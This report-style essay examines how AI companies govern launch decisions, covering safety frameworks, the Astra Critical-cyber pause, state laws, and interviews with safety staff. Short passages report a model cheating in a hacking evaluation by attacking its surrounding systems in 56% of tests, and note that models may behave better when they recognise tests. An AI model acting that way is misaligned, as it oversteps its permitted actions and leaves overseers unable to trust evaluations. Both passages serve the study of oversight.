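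Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met one of its own thresholds. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic based its finding on the models it expected to build. Its policy at the time did not require a halt. Anthropic's plans for this stage include logging all critical development work and searching the logs for threats, doing ambitious security research, testing alignment systematically, and getting outside review of its Risk Reports. OpenAI's nearest threshold is higher, at roughly five times the 2024 pace of progress, but if a model reached it, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

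Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The policy does not appear to have required this, though Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. The decision counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never let safety interfere much with its business. But executives made that decision, and a safety team could not have insisted on it under the policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the company's new steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also called for legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves.

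### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body has to find the case adequate before general release. Google does not specify which body, though an earlier version of the framework gave internal councils as examples.

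Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 has two main risk thresholds, high and critical. Meta would not release a model that reached the high threshold until safeguards had lowered the risk, and would stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold. A leadership team approves the release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, took a more numerical approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. For example, it aimed for its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. A number like this leaves less to argue about, but it is only as useful as the test behind it. xAI assigns risks to named owners and describes no separate body that approves a release.

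| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board |
| Anthropic | In-house experts, sometimes outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust in some cases | Nobody named in the policy |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | Nobody named in the policy |
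| Meta | Research, product and specialist reviewers | A leadership team | Nobody named in the policy |
| xAI | Owners of particular risks | Not specified | Nobody named in the policy |

A company's board can usually overrule its executives even if the safety policy doesn't mention the board. Naming the board still helps safety staff, because they then know that appealing to it is a normal part of the procedure. Anthropic's officer is the only person in these policies who clearly has the power to stop a launch on safety grounds without also being responsible for the wider business.

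### Escape clauses

OpenAI reserves the right to change its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

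The argument for this clause is that once anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict filters at OpenAI may inconvenience its customers without protecting anybody. This is most convincing when anyone can download the rival's model, since its developer cannot withdraw it. But the clause also gives a product team a stronger argument for loosening safeguards each time a competitor is careless. OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards above the rival's standard, but it could lower them almost to that level. Its leadership would also decide whether the clause's conditions were met.

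OpenAI applies a milder form of the same reasoning in every safeguard review. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce this publicly. A product manager could therefore argue, without asking anyone to invoke the escape clause, that a rival's release has made a safeguard less valuable.

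Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar exception, which allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3's commitments depend much more on what rivals do. Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the automated-research threshold, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety if every competitor with such a model can show that the model is under control. In a close race with at least one careless competitor, neither promise would require a delay.

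Version 3 makes this argument harder to use. If the risks from other companies play a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust both have to approve the Risk Report, so executives have to persuade people who do not run the products. At OpenAI, the board may reverse such a decision but does not have to approve it first.

Companies can also change their policies. At OpenAI, leadership decides on amendments after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and two of them changed how it defined the threshold for automated research. Under the July version, the company would not count the threshold as crossed if progress were steady or slowing,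 even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The exact definition mattered within weeks. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, an outside evaluator with access to the confidential version, disagreed about how clear this was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. By METR's calculation, the report's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold, as Zinner reported. A result that close required judgement, and Anthropic's executives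 had the final say on the assessment.

### The rule in practice: Astra

OpenAI's rule for Critical cyber capabilities required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. In August 2026, Astra became the first model to test the rule.

OpenAI's published threshold for a Critical model described one that could attack many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, the company concluded only that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold, but it began treating Astra as a possible Critical model that day. This was the most favourable reading of the policy for a safety team, because staff who wanted stricter controls did not have to wait for proof. OpenAI did not confirm the Critical rating until 1 September.

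OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger protection against theft of the model, and monitoring whenever Astra worked as an agent. Some Astra training and tests met them by 18 August. Of the remaining work, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

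The policy gave OpenAI little guidance on when to resume training. The 2025 text detailed security practices for the High level but not for Critical, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the policy when it announced the training pause. OpenAI's staff therefore had to develop the standard for restarting work while researchers waited. A product team could not easily argue that Astra needed no extra controls, but both sides could argue about how strict those controls should be.

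It is also unclear how much of the slowdown came from the rule. OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. Axios reported that an OpenAI engineer had told a security conference earlier in the week of 7 August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". That suggests some slowing had begun before the finding about Astra. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, and that its policy had committed it to a pause at the Critical threshold. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. The company had an alarming accident and a written commitment at almost the same time, so it is impossible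 to tell from its behaviour what either would have achieved alone.

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. On 1 September it announced that Astra was a Critical model and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical.

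OpenAI had evidence that the changes had helped. For example, it built an evaluation from the hardest tasks in the hacking exercise behind the Hugging Face incident, in which models could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original exercise, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the evaluation, set the new requirements and judged that Astra had met them.

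The rule probably made it easier for safety staff to get the work slowed. It helped much less in deciding when to resume, because OpenAI had not set the conditions in advance. OpenAI did not invoke the escape clause about careless rivals in any of its three posts about Astra before the release.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow these procedures. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not name a decision-maker or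 give safety staff a veto.

In principle, this considerably strengthens the position of safety staff, because an executive who ignores the published procedure may be breaking the law, but much depends on what the company puts in the document. OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes the Critical level of cyber capability in almost the same words as the *Preparedness Framework* but omits the promise to halt development. It does commit OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. Anthropic also uses separate documents to comply with SB 53. Both companies have therefore kept some of their strongest language in voluntary policies. Those policies may still have some legal force, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

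A developer can also revise its SB 53 framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees revisions. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, executives, and the company's top lawyer can all propose changes. Material changes go to the board's safety committee for oversight. A safety team that wants to make a promise legally binding therefore has to persuade the company's lawyers as well as its executives.

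New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither of the other states requires this. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that executives had skipped a step or ignored their own criteria, which outsiders can rarely learn from a system card.

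The European Union goes into the most detail about how companies should organise themselves internally. Developers can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to divide responsibility for the most serious risks into four parts. A board committee can oversee the work, while the executives who run research and products own the risks. Someone at executive level, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those executives and should not also run research or products. Internal or external auditors check that the arrangements work. Signatories also agree to provide enough staff, money and computing power. OpenAI gives the oversight role for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

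The code also contains something like a binding rule. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if its serious risks are acceptable, but each company defines "acceptable" for itself. The risk officer described in the code would be more independent than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the officer could not also be responsible for the product under review. But the code does not give the officer a veto. An executive could hear the officer's objections, decide that the model met the company's criteria and release it.

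## How safety teams choose which risks to contest

Safety staff do not have to bargain over a risk that a binding rule already covers. They have to persuade others to address the remaining risks, and a team that can win only a few arguments before a launch has to choose which ones to start. Interviews with people who have done this work suggest that they choose partly by how bad a harm would be and partly by whether they expect to win, so they leave some serious problems alone.

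### The interview studies

Three groups of researchers interviewed safety staff between 2019 and 2023, mostly people whose companies called their work "AI ethics" or "responsible AI". Rakova, Yang and colleagues spoke to 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI by themselves, and 11 did it outside their official jobs. The interviewees most often described employers that acted only under pressure from the press or regulators.

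*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports three main obstacles that interviewees described: launch dates, company targets that left out ethics, and constant reorganisations. The study draws on 25 interviews, four of them with machine-learning staff who did not specialise in ethics, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

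Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. The interviewees had much more control over measuring a problem than over getting it fixed. One worked at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures. When this person joined a major launch, the message from leadership was that the team had three months before shipping and that its findings didn't matter.

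The interviews for these three studies ended before Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and before most of the other rules and laws described above existed.

A newer study, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025; final version presented in June 2026), covers the people whom safety staff have to persuade. The researchers interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in several countries. Only about half of the people surveyed described themselves as product managers, and about a fifth worked in information technology, so the survey is better evidence about companies that use AI than about those that build the leading models. Google paid for the research, and a large Californian technology company helped to recruit the interviewees.

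All four studies rely on what people said about their own work, and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to take part. None focused on teams that test models for catastrophic risks. Still, the three studies of safety staff used separate samples over about four years and reached the same main finding, that these staff rarely had authority over a product and had to influence decisions by other means.

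### How teams ration their requests

The simplest way to ration requests is to work on fewer problems. The staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed prioritised flaws in widely used products, easy fixes in minor products, and crises. Fixing a flaw in a popular product helps many people and gives the team a large number to show executives. Easy fixes bring quick successes and let the team try new methods safely. In a crisis, such as a period of public unrest, product teams let safety staff do far more than usual. One engineer used such a period to build a way to distinguish types of sensitive content, which led to a broader project that continued after the crisis.

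These priorities make sense for a small team, and the harm a flaw does depends partly on how many people it affects. But they give the team little reason to work on a flaw that badly hurts a small group and is hard to fix, until that flaw becomes a crisis.

Many staff also present safety as product quality. One interviewee, whom Ali and colleagues call Kate, said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Others argued that businesses would buy more from a company whose language models invented fewer facts and produced less abuse. Some chose this language to avoid an argument about values, while others believed that safety and quality were the same.

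Some problems are hard to classify as either safety or quality problems. In Google's *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, a podcast interview with two members of the Gemini safety team, Ferreira asked whether a model that flatters its users has a safety problem or a quality problem. He had worked on Google's search rankings, where the line between the two was much clearer.

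The argument from quality fails when a harm doesn't make the product worse for most users, or when fixing the harm would make it worse. A product manager on an ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a fairness problem carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Arguments from quality can also work against a safety team. At one social media company, executives wanted to reduce all political and civic content because users would find the platform more entertaining without it, and a safety team had to argue that some of this content was good for society.

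Another tactic is to build tools that take product teams almost no effort to use. Engineers at large technology companies constantly run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a feature on real users. Some safety teams added measures of fairness or toxicity to the software that runs these tests, so that engineers saw the results next to their usual business figures. Another team found that engineers could not make sense of results for hundreds of groups of users, so it looked for a few summary numbers to replace them. Tools like these use up little of a friction budget, but they don't oblige anyone to act. One person who had worked on such a measure said that getting it included was a separate matter from getting people to act on it.

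Safety staff also try to get involved early, when the product team can still change direction easily. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had their best experiences when product teams consulted them during the design stage. More often, teams came to them after training a model and shortly before launching it, so any large change had to be rushed. Safety teams do not always control when they get involved. A product manager in the 2023 interviews said that product teams sometimes kept their release dates secret.

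Safety staff who join a project late have to ask for less. Some agreed on a schedule with the product team, under which the team fixed the most important problems before launch and the rest over the next few releases. One engineer mostly suggested fixes that a team could apply at the end of development, and avoided asking for new training data. Working this way adds some protection, but it favours superficial fixes. At one company, staff rushed out a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems.

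Safety staff who lack formal power depend heavily on whom they know. A trust and safety worker whom Ali and colleagues call Dave asked around to find out which members of a product team had the most influence, and made sure they were there when he presented his results. Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, said she had to message engineers often enough to get things done without annoying them. Safety staff put more effort into product teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up entirely on teams that did not.

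This preserves goodwill, but it means that a product may get less scrutiny because its managers are unfriendly. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up. Yet academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Reorganisations can also end relationships that took months to build. One intern at a large technology company, for example, had three bosses in three months.

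A friendly product manager may not have enough power to help. The product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed mostly saw themselves as "guardrails", who upheld standards set by senior managers, rather than "gatekeepers", who decided what was acceptable. Some assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethical questions. In the survey, 46.9% of respondents had taken steps to protect data privacy, which one person can often do alone. Only 14.2% had carried out adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), which usually takes a trained team. A safety team can get help with privacy through a good relationship with a product manager, but it probably needs support from senior managers for adversarial testing.

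The survey fits this interpretation. People whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of having done adversarial testing, though the difference in likelihood is smaller. If 5% of people without a policy had done such testing, that ratio would mean about 43% of people with one had, or roughly nine times the share. The policy may not have caused the difference, since a company that takes testing seriously is also more likely to write a policy.

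### Accounts from inside Google and OpenAI

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Google DeepMind safety researcher Neel Nanda said that a safety technique has to meet several conditions before the company will use it in a leading model. It has to solve a problem that the people in charge care about, without making the model noticeably worse, for example by blocking ordinary requests. It also has to be cheap to run and easy to add to the existing software.

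Nanda thinks researchers often overlook the last of these. For example, he imagined strengthening the concept "be ethical" inside Gemini while it runs. This would take very little extra computing power, but engineers would have to change complex, carefully optimised code that many other teams use, and each team would have to check whether the change affected its own work. A separate filter that only reads the model's finished text would meet much less resistance, even if it needed more computing power.

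He advises looking for techniques that other people already want for their own reasons. For instance, reading a model's chain of thought to catch it cheating on tasks helps a company build a better product now. The same system could later be used to detect more dangerous behaviour, and extending a system the company already uses is easier than introducing a new one. He also recommends that safety staff write the code themselves, so that they can say "Please accept my pull request" (a finished change that only needs approval) instead of asking busy engineers to build it.

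Nanda also emphasizes reputation. He wants safety staff to say when a fear is exaggerated, so that decision-makers will listen when something is actually worrying. He credits this approach for much of his manager Rohin Shah's influence at DeepMind. A safety team that follows it has to let some minor issues go, or at least describe them as minor. But nobody can be sure in advance which unlikely dangers are exaggerated, and a researcher who wants to keep a reputation for good sense may be slow to raise one.

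Thresholds help with this problem. Nanda likes company policies on severe risks because they create "managed crises". When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early warning level for hacking ability, people at DeepMind became much more interested in safeguards, although nothing had gone wrong. His team can prepare for such moments by deciding on its own to study a risk that may matter in six or twelve months. It needs other people's agreement only to put the result into a product.

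The Gemini safety team, by contrast, described being short of time for this. Ferreira said one team used to fix the current model while another did long-term research on future ones. The two now work together, because research that might once have taken two years has to be ready for a model due in six months. Barnes, a product manager on the team, said there were "not enough hours in the day" to solve both today's problems and future ones. He thought the shortage would be worse at companies without Google's research staff.

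Ferreira also said that some fixes take much longer than others. If a user finds a jailbreak, the team can very quickly block that exact wording, but a slightly different wording will still get through. Extra training on a specific problem takes weeks, mostly because people have to design the training and prepare the data. Google has also developed narrower methods that take a couple of hours to train and a couple more to release. These methods matter for rationing because a team that can fix a problem properly in an afternoon has much less reason to settle for a superficial repair or ask for a delay.

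OpenAI's product policy team, part of the company's strategy organisation, advises product teams and writes the rules for users. Brian Fuller, one of its leaders, described its work in *Values in AI* (Frazier and Fuller, 2025). A product team sends a sketch of what it wants to build. People from across the company then list everything that could go wrong, put the risks in a large table and propose ways to reduce them. The product team must agree to these measures, which must also fit its vision for the product and the resources available. Staff then test the measures and try again if a test fails.

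Fuller said he had never seen this process fail, but he was speaking publicly as an OpenAI employee, so his statement is weak evidence that it always works. In the process he described, a measure that would spoil the product team's vision can drop out during the discussion, before anyone would call it a dispute. He also said that all of his team's decisions were shaped by the company's main business goals and by what lawmakers and regulators were thinking about.

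His account of OpenAI's priorities is more encouraging. When he began working on AI policy, people mostly worried about offensive or politically biased replies. By 2025 he thought they should worry less about these and more about biological weapons, because models had become good enough to make that danger real. A safety team's attention can therefore move towards graver risks even when arguments about the old ones remain easier to win.

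At Meta, Fuller learned the value of working with other departments. He wrote the rules on nudity for an image generator, replacing a complicated policy with a short list of body parts that the model must not show. Within a week the model was producing pictures of completely naked people without those parts. He and two colleagues, one from legal and one from engineering, then set up a system for writing AI policy together. In an earlier job at Meta, he had to refuse advertisers who wanted the company to remove critical posts. The sales staff were angry because clients shouted at them after each refusal, so he offered to join the calls and take the complaints himself.

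### Handing the choice to product teams and software

A company can also save its reviewers' time by deciding that most changes don't need human review. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported on internal documents describing Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Under the old system, human assessors had to approve a change to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp before it could reach billions of users, which gave them something close to a veto. Under the new one, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team can launch once it confirms that it has met these requirements.

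Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and was checking the results. But the documents showed it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch products. He added that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

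Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report, saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. People write the rules in advance, for example on when a product must delete data, and software applies them. Sherman confirmed that product teams would get an instant decision after completing a questionnaire, so the two sides mostly agree about the procedure. They differ over who decides whether a case needs human review. According to the slide that Allyn and Bond described, product teams would mostly decide this, while Sherman said that people would assess any problem that the software flagged or that its rules did not cover.

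Safety teams have good reason to automate routine reviews. If software can check a hundred small changes against a known rule, assessors have more time for the few that raise new questions, and product teams have less reason to resent them. This would have much the same effect as a larger friction budget. But a questionnaire covers only the risks its writers thought of. A product team has no reason to ask for a human review if it doesn't recognise a new risk, and even if it does, it may prefer not to wait.

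Whether the remaining assessors get more time also depends on how many the company keeps. Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025 because technology could now handle routine work, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number at more than 100. At least part of the benefit to Meta therefore seems to have been lower costs. Meta has since gone further with a different kind of review, the checking of posts and advertisements. It wants AI to do more than 90% of that work for some formats by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

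### What makes a risk winnable

Safety staff are more likely to win a dispute if they can measure the harm, trace it to the product, point to a law, show that it would embarrass the company, or fix it cheaply.

Measurement matters because product teams work towards numbers. One interviewee complained to Ahlawat and colleagues that a safety argument can't compete with a promise to add 20% to the main target by the end of the quarter. When safety staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers often asked what score they needed, such as 80% or 85%, and usually nobody could say. Dave told Ali and colleagues that a chief executive making ethics or fairness one of the company's main targets "would have just changed everything".

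Staff may be able to measure a harm but still find it hard to blame on a particular product. The intern with three bosses had the job of finding evidence that a social platform's design led to bad events in real life. The evidence had to be strong enough to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the design alone than by slowing things down. He saw no such evidence while he worked there. A safety team also can't point to a harm it prevented, so it may struggle to justify its budget the following year.

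Legal exposure was the most effective argument in the 2023 interviews. One person said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. But several people said that legal compliance had taken over much of their team's time and left too little for other problems, such as explaining to users how a system makes decisions. The newer laws in California, New York and Illinois could give teams the same argument for contesting catastrophic risks, which had little legal backing in 2023.

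Fear of embarrassment works in a similar way. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed would ask in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the American investigative news organisation. One shared screenshots of a system's bad results with important colleagues. But a company may decide to risk the embarrassment. Some people who worked on generative AI in 2023 said their companies had known about certain problems that later dominated the news, and had chosen not to fix them before release.

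An easy fix can make up for weaknesses in the rest of the argument, since a product manager who doubts that a harm is real may still accept a change that takes an hour. Conversely, a product team may reject a well-argued change if it would have to give up too much. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the safety team wanted to block certain sensitive requests and replies because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the ability to handle these requests as a selling point. It kept that feature, which had worried the safety team most, but finally accepted stricter advice on other parts of the system, where it had less to give up.

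Staff who take a personal risk by objecting also have a reason to prefer disputes they can win. Sam, who used to work at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to be very loud about slowing things down. Dave left a job partly because he expected to be the one who would have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with nothing to protect him if he did.

### An invented example with four risks

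The numbers in this example are made up. A safety team has a friction budget of ten days of delay for one launch, and it is worried about four risks. The launch waits while the two sides test a problem and argue about it, so each dispute uses the same number of days from the budget whether the team wins or loses. The value of a dispute is the harm the team would prevent by winning it, in arbitrary units.

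| Risk | Days of delay | Value if the team wins | Chance of winning | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Embarrassing output | 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Slow harm to heavy users | 4 | 12 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Rare severe misuse | 8 | 40 | 0.1 | 4.0 |

If the team looks only at value, it contests legal exposure and rare severe misuse, which together take ten days and have a value of 44, more than any other combination that fits the budget. But the team will probably lose the argument over severe misuse. When each value is multiplied by the chance of winning, this choice prevents only 7.6 units of harm on average, while contesting the other three risks takes nine days and prevents 11.2. A team that wants to prevent as much harm as it can will therefore not contest severe misuse, even if everyone on the team knows it is the gravest risk on the list.

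Contesting severe misuse has a low chance of success, but its value is so large that it ties for the highest score in the last column. However, it takes eight days, and in that time the team could contest any two of the other risks and prevent almost twice as much harm on average.

Fairly small changes would reverse the decision. If better evidence raised the chance of winning on severe misuse from 10% to just over 19%, the team should contest it along with legal exposure. If the team could settle the argument over severe misuse in five days instead of eight, it could contest severe misuse, legal exposure and embarrassing output together, for an average of 11.6. The result also assumes that lost arguments use up the budget. If only the arguments it won counted against the budget, the team could raise all four risks and expect to use 6.2 days, although winning all four would take 17.

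A team that made the same calculation before every launch would never contest severe misuse and would have little reason to gather evidence that might improve its chances next time.

Suppose company policy makes the safeguard against severe misuse mandatory, and everyone agrees the policy applies. The team gets the full 40 units without an argument. If the eight days don't count against its budget, it can still contest the other three risks, and the average total rises from 11.2 to 51.2. The launch could then be up to 17 days late, and the product team may not care whether the policy or the safety team added those days. If executives count all of them against the safety team, it has two days left. It can then contest legal exposure, for an average total of 43.6, but not embarrassing output or the slow harm to heavy users.

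## Who has to prove what before a launch

A safety team's chance of winning a dispute depends partly on what the company does when the evidence is inconclusive. If the launch goes ahead unless someone shows that the product is dangerous, the safety team has the burden of proof. If the launch waits until someone shows that the product is safe enough, the product team has it. Companies often don't write down which team has the burden, and it can shift from one team to the other during a single review.

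How strong the evidence has to be matters as much as who has to provide it. A safety team that has to prove a risk can still win often if executives will delay a launch over a modest suspicion, and if the product team has to prove safety instead, one test that finds no problems may be enough.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the burden of proof depends on the stage of the review. The strictest requirements normally apply only after someone finds that a model has crossed a threshold, which favours the product team if the tests are unclear. Once the model has crossed it, someone has to show that the safeguards are sufficient, which favours the safety team. In August 2026 OpenAI shifted the burden at the earlier stage too, when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level.

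### How the burden moves to the objector

A simple calculation shows why the length of testing matters. Suppose testers are looking for one kind of failure, such as a model deleting files without permission, and find none in *n* independent trials. If the model really fails in a fraction *q* of cases, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives, when *q* is small,

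$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean trials, testers can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

If a team runs 1,000 trials a day for a week and none of the 7,000 fails, the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 2,300. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take 30 days.

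Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and a week of testing has about an even chance of finding a failure. If the safety team has the burden of proof, the product has about an even chance of launching with the flaw undetected. At ten million uses a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day. If the product team had to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, a week without failures would not be enough, and the launch would have to wait.

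The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them, in which case testers may learn very little from thousands more trials of the same kind.

A short test period makes an inconclusive result more likely, which hurts whichever team has the burden of proof. A fixed launch date tends to put that burden on the safety team. Once executives have announced a date and invited customers, the launch goes ahead unless someone persuades them to delay it. If a test is unfinished, the safety team has to justify asking for more time. Executives do have a reason to set dates, because no number of clean trials can bring 3/*n* down to zero, and safety staff who had to be certain could go on testing forever.

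A preference for measured results has a similar effect. If only measured risks can delay a launch, a risk that is hard to measure will seldom delay one, however serious it is. An A/B test can measure within days how much users like a new model. A tester who thinks the model seems manipulative may have no measurements, and designing a good test for manipulation could take longer than the launch schedule allows. After OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, a safety researcher at another organisation told Fortune (2025) that this risk was difficult to evaluate before release and that usage rules were a reasonable way to handle it. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, thought the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

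Numbers also protect product teams, because a product manager can check how a tester arrived at a failure rate but can't check an impression. A tester who simply dislikes a model's style should not be able to stop its release.

The right standard of proof depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a delay costs *C*, a flawed launch would cause a loss of *L*, and the delay would certainly reveal and fix any flaw. Delaying is then worthwhile if the probability of a flaw is greater than *C*/*L*. If the delay costs $10 million and the flaw would do $50 million of damage, the company should delay when it thinks a flaw is more than 20% likely. If the flaw would do $10 billion of damage, it should delay at anything above 0.1%. A company that demands equally strong evidence for every objection will therefore dismiss some warnings about catastrophic risks that it should act on. In practice,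 a delay may not reveal the flaw, so the probability needed to justify a delay is higher.

### Two launches with little time for testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, its model for text, speech and images, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet it. Three people familiar with the matter said some safety staff had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

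An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them. This person also said the timing had been squeezed and OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

These accounts are compatible, since a team can finish every planned test in a week and still have no time to look into a strange result. According to the Post, staff had expected GPT-4o to pass but complained that OpenAI had treated the tests as an afterthought. Because the launch date was already set, anyone who raised a worrying result would have had to overturn a plan that many other people in the company were working towards.

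The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that further analysis after GPT-4o's launch had found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's system card, published that August, rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, and company policy at the time allowed the release of medium-risk models. More time would probably have given OpenAI a better picture of the model before millions of people used it, but might not have changed the decision to release it.

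In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from several months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, a model designed to reason through problems before answering. The report drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. One person testing o3 called the schedule "reckless" and blamed it on greater demand for the technology.

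Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. This is a reasonable defence for some tests. If software can run 10,000 trials a day where people could run 100, a day of testing provides as much evidence as 100 days did before, at least about failures the software can recognise. Automation helps much less with dangers nobody has thought to test for. A person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers had discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

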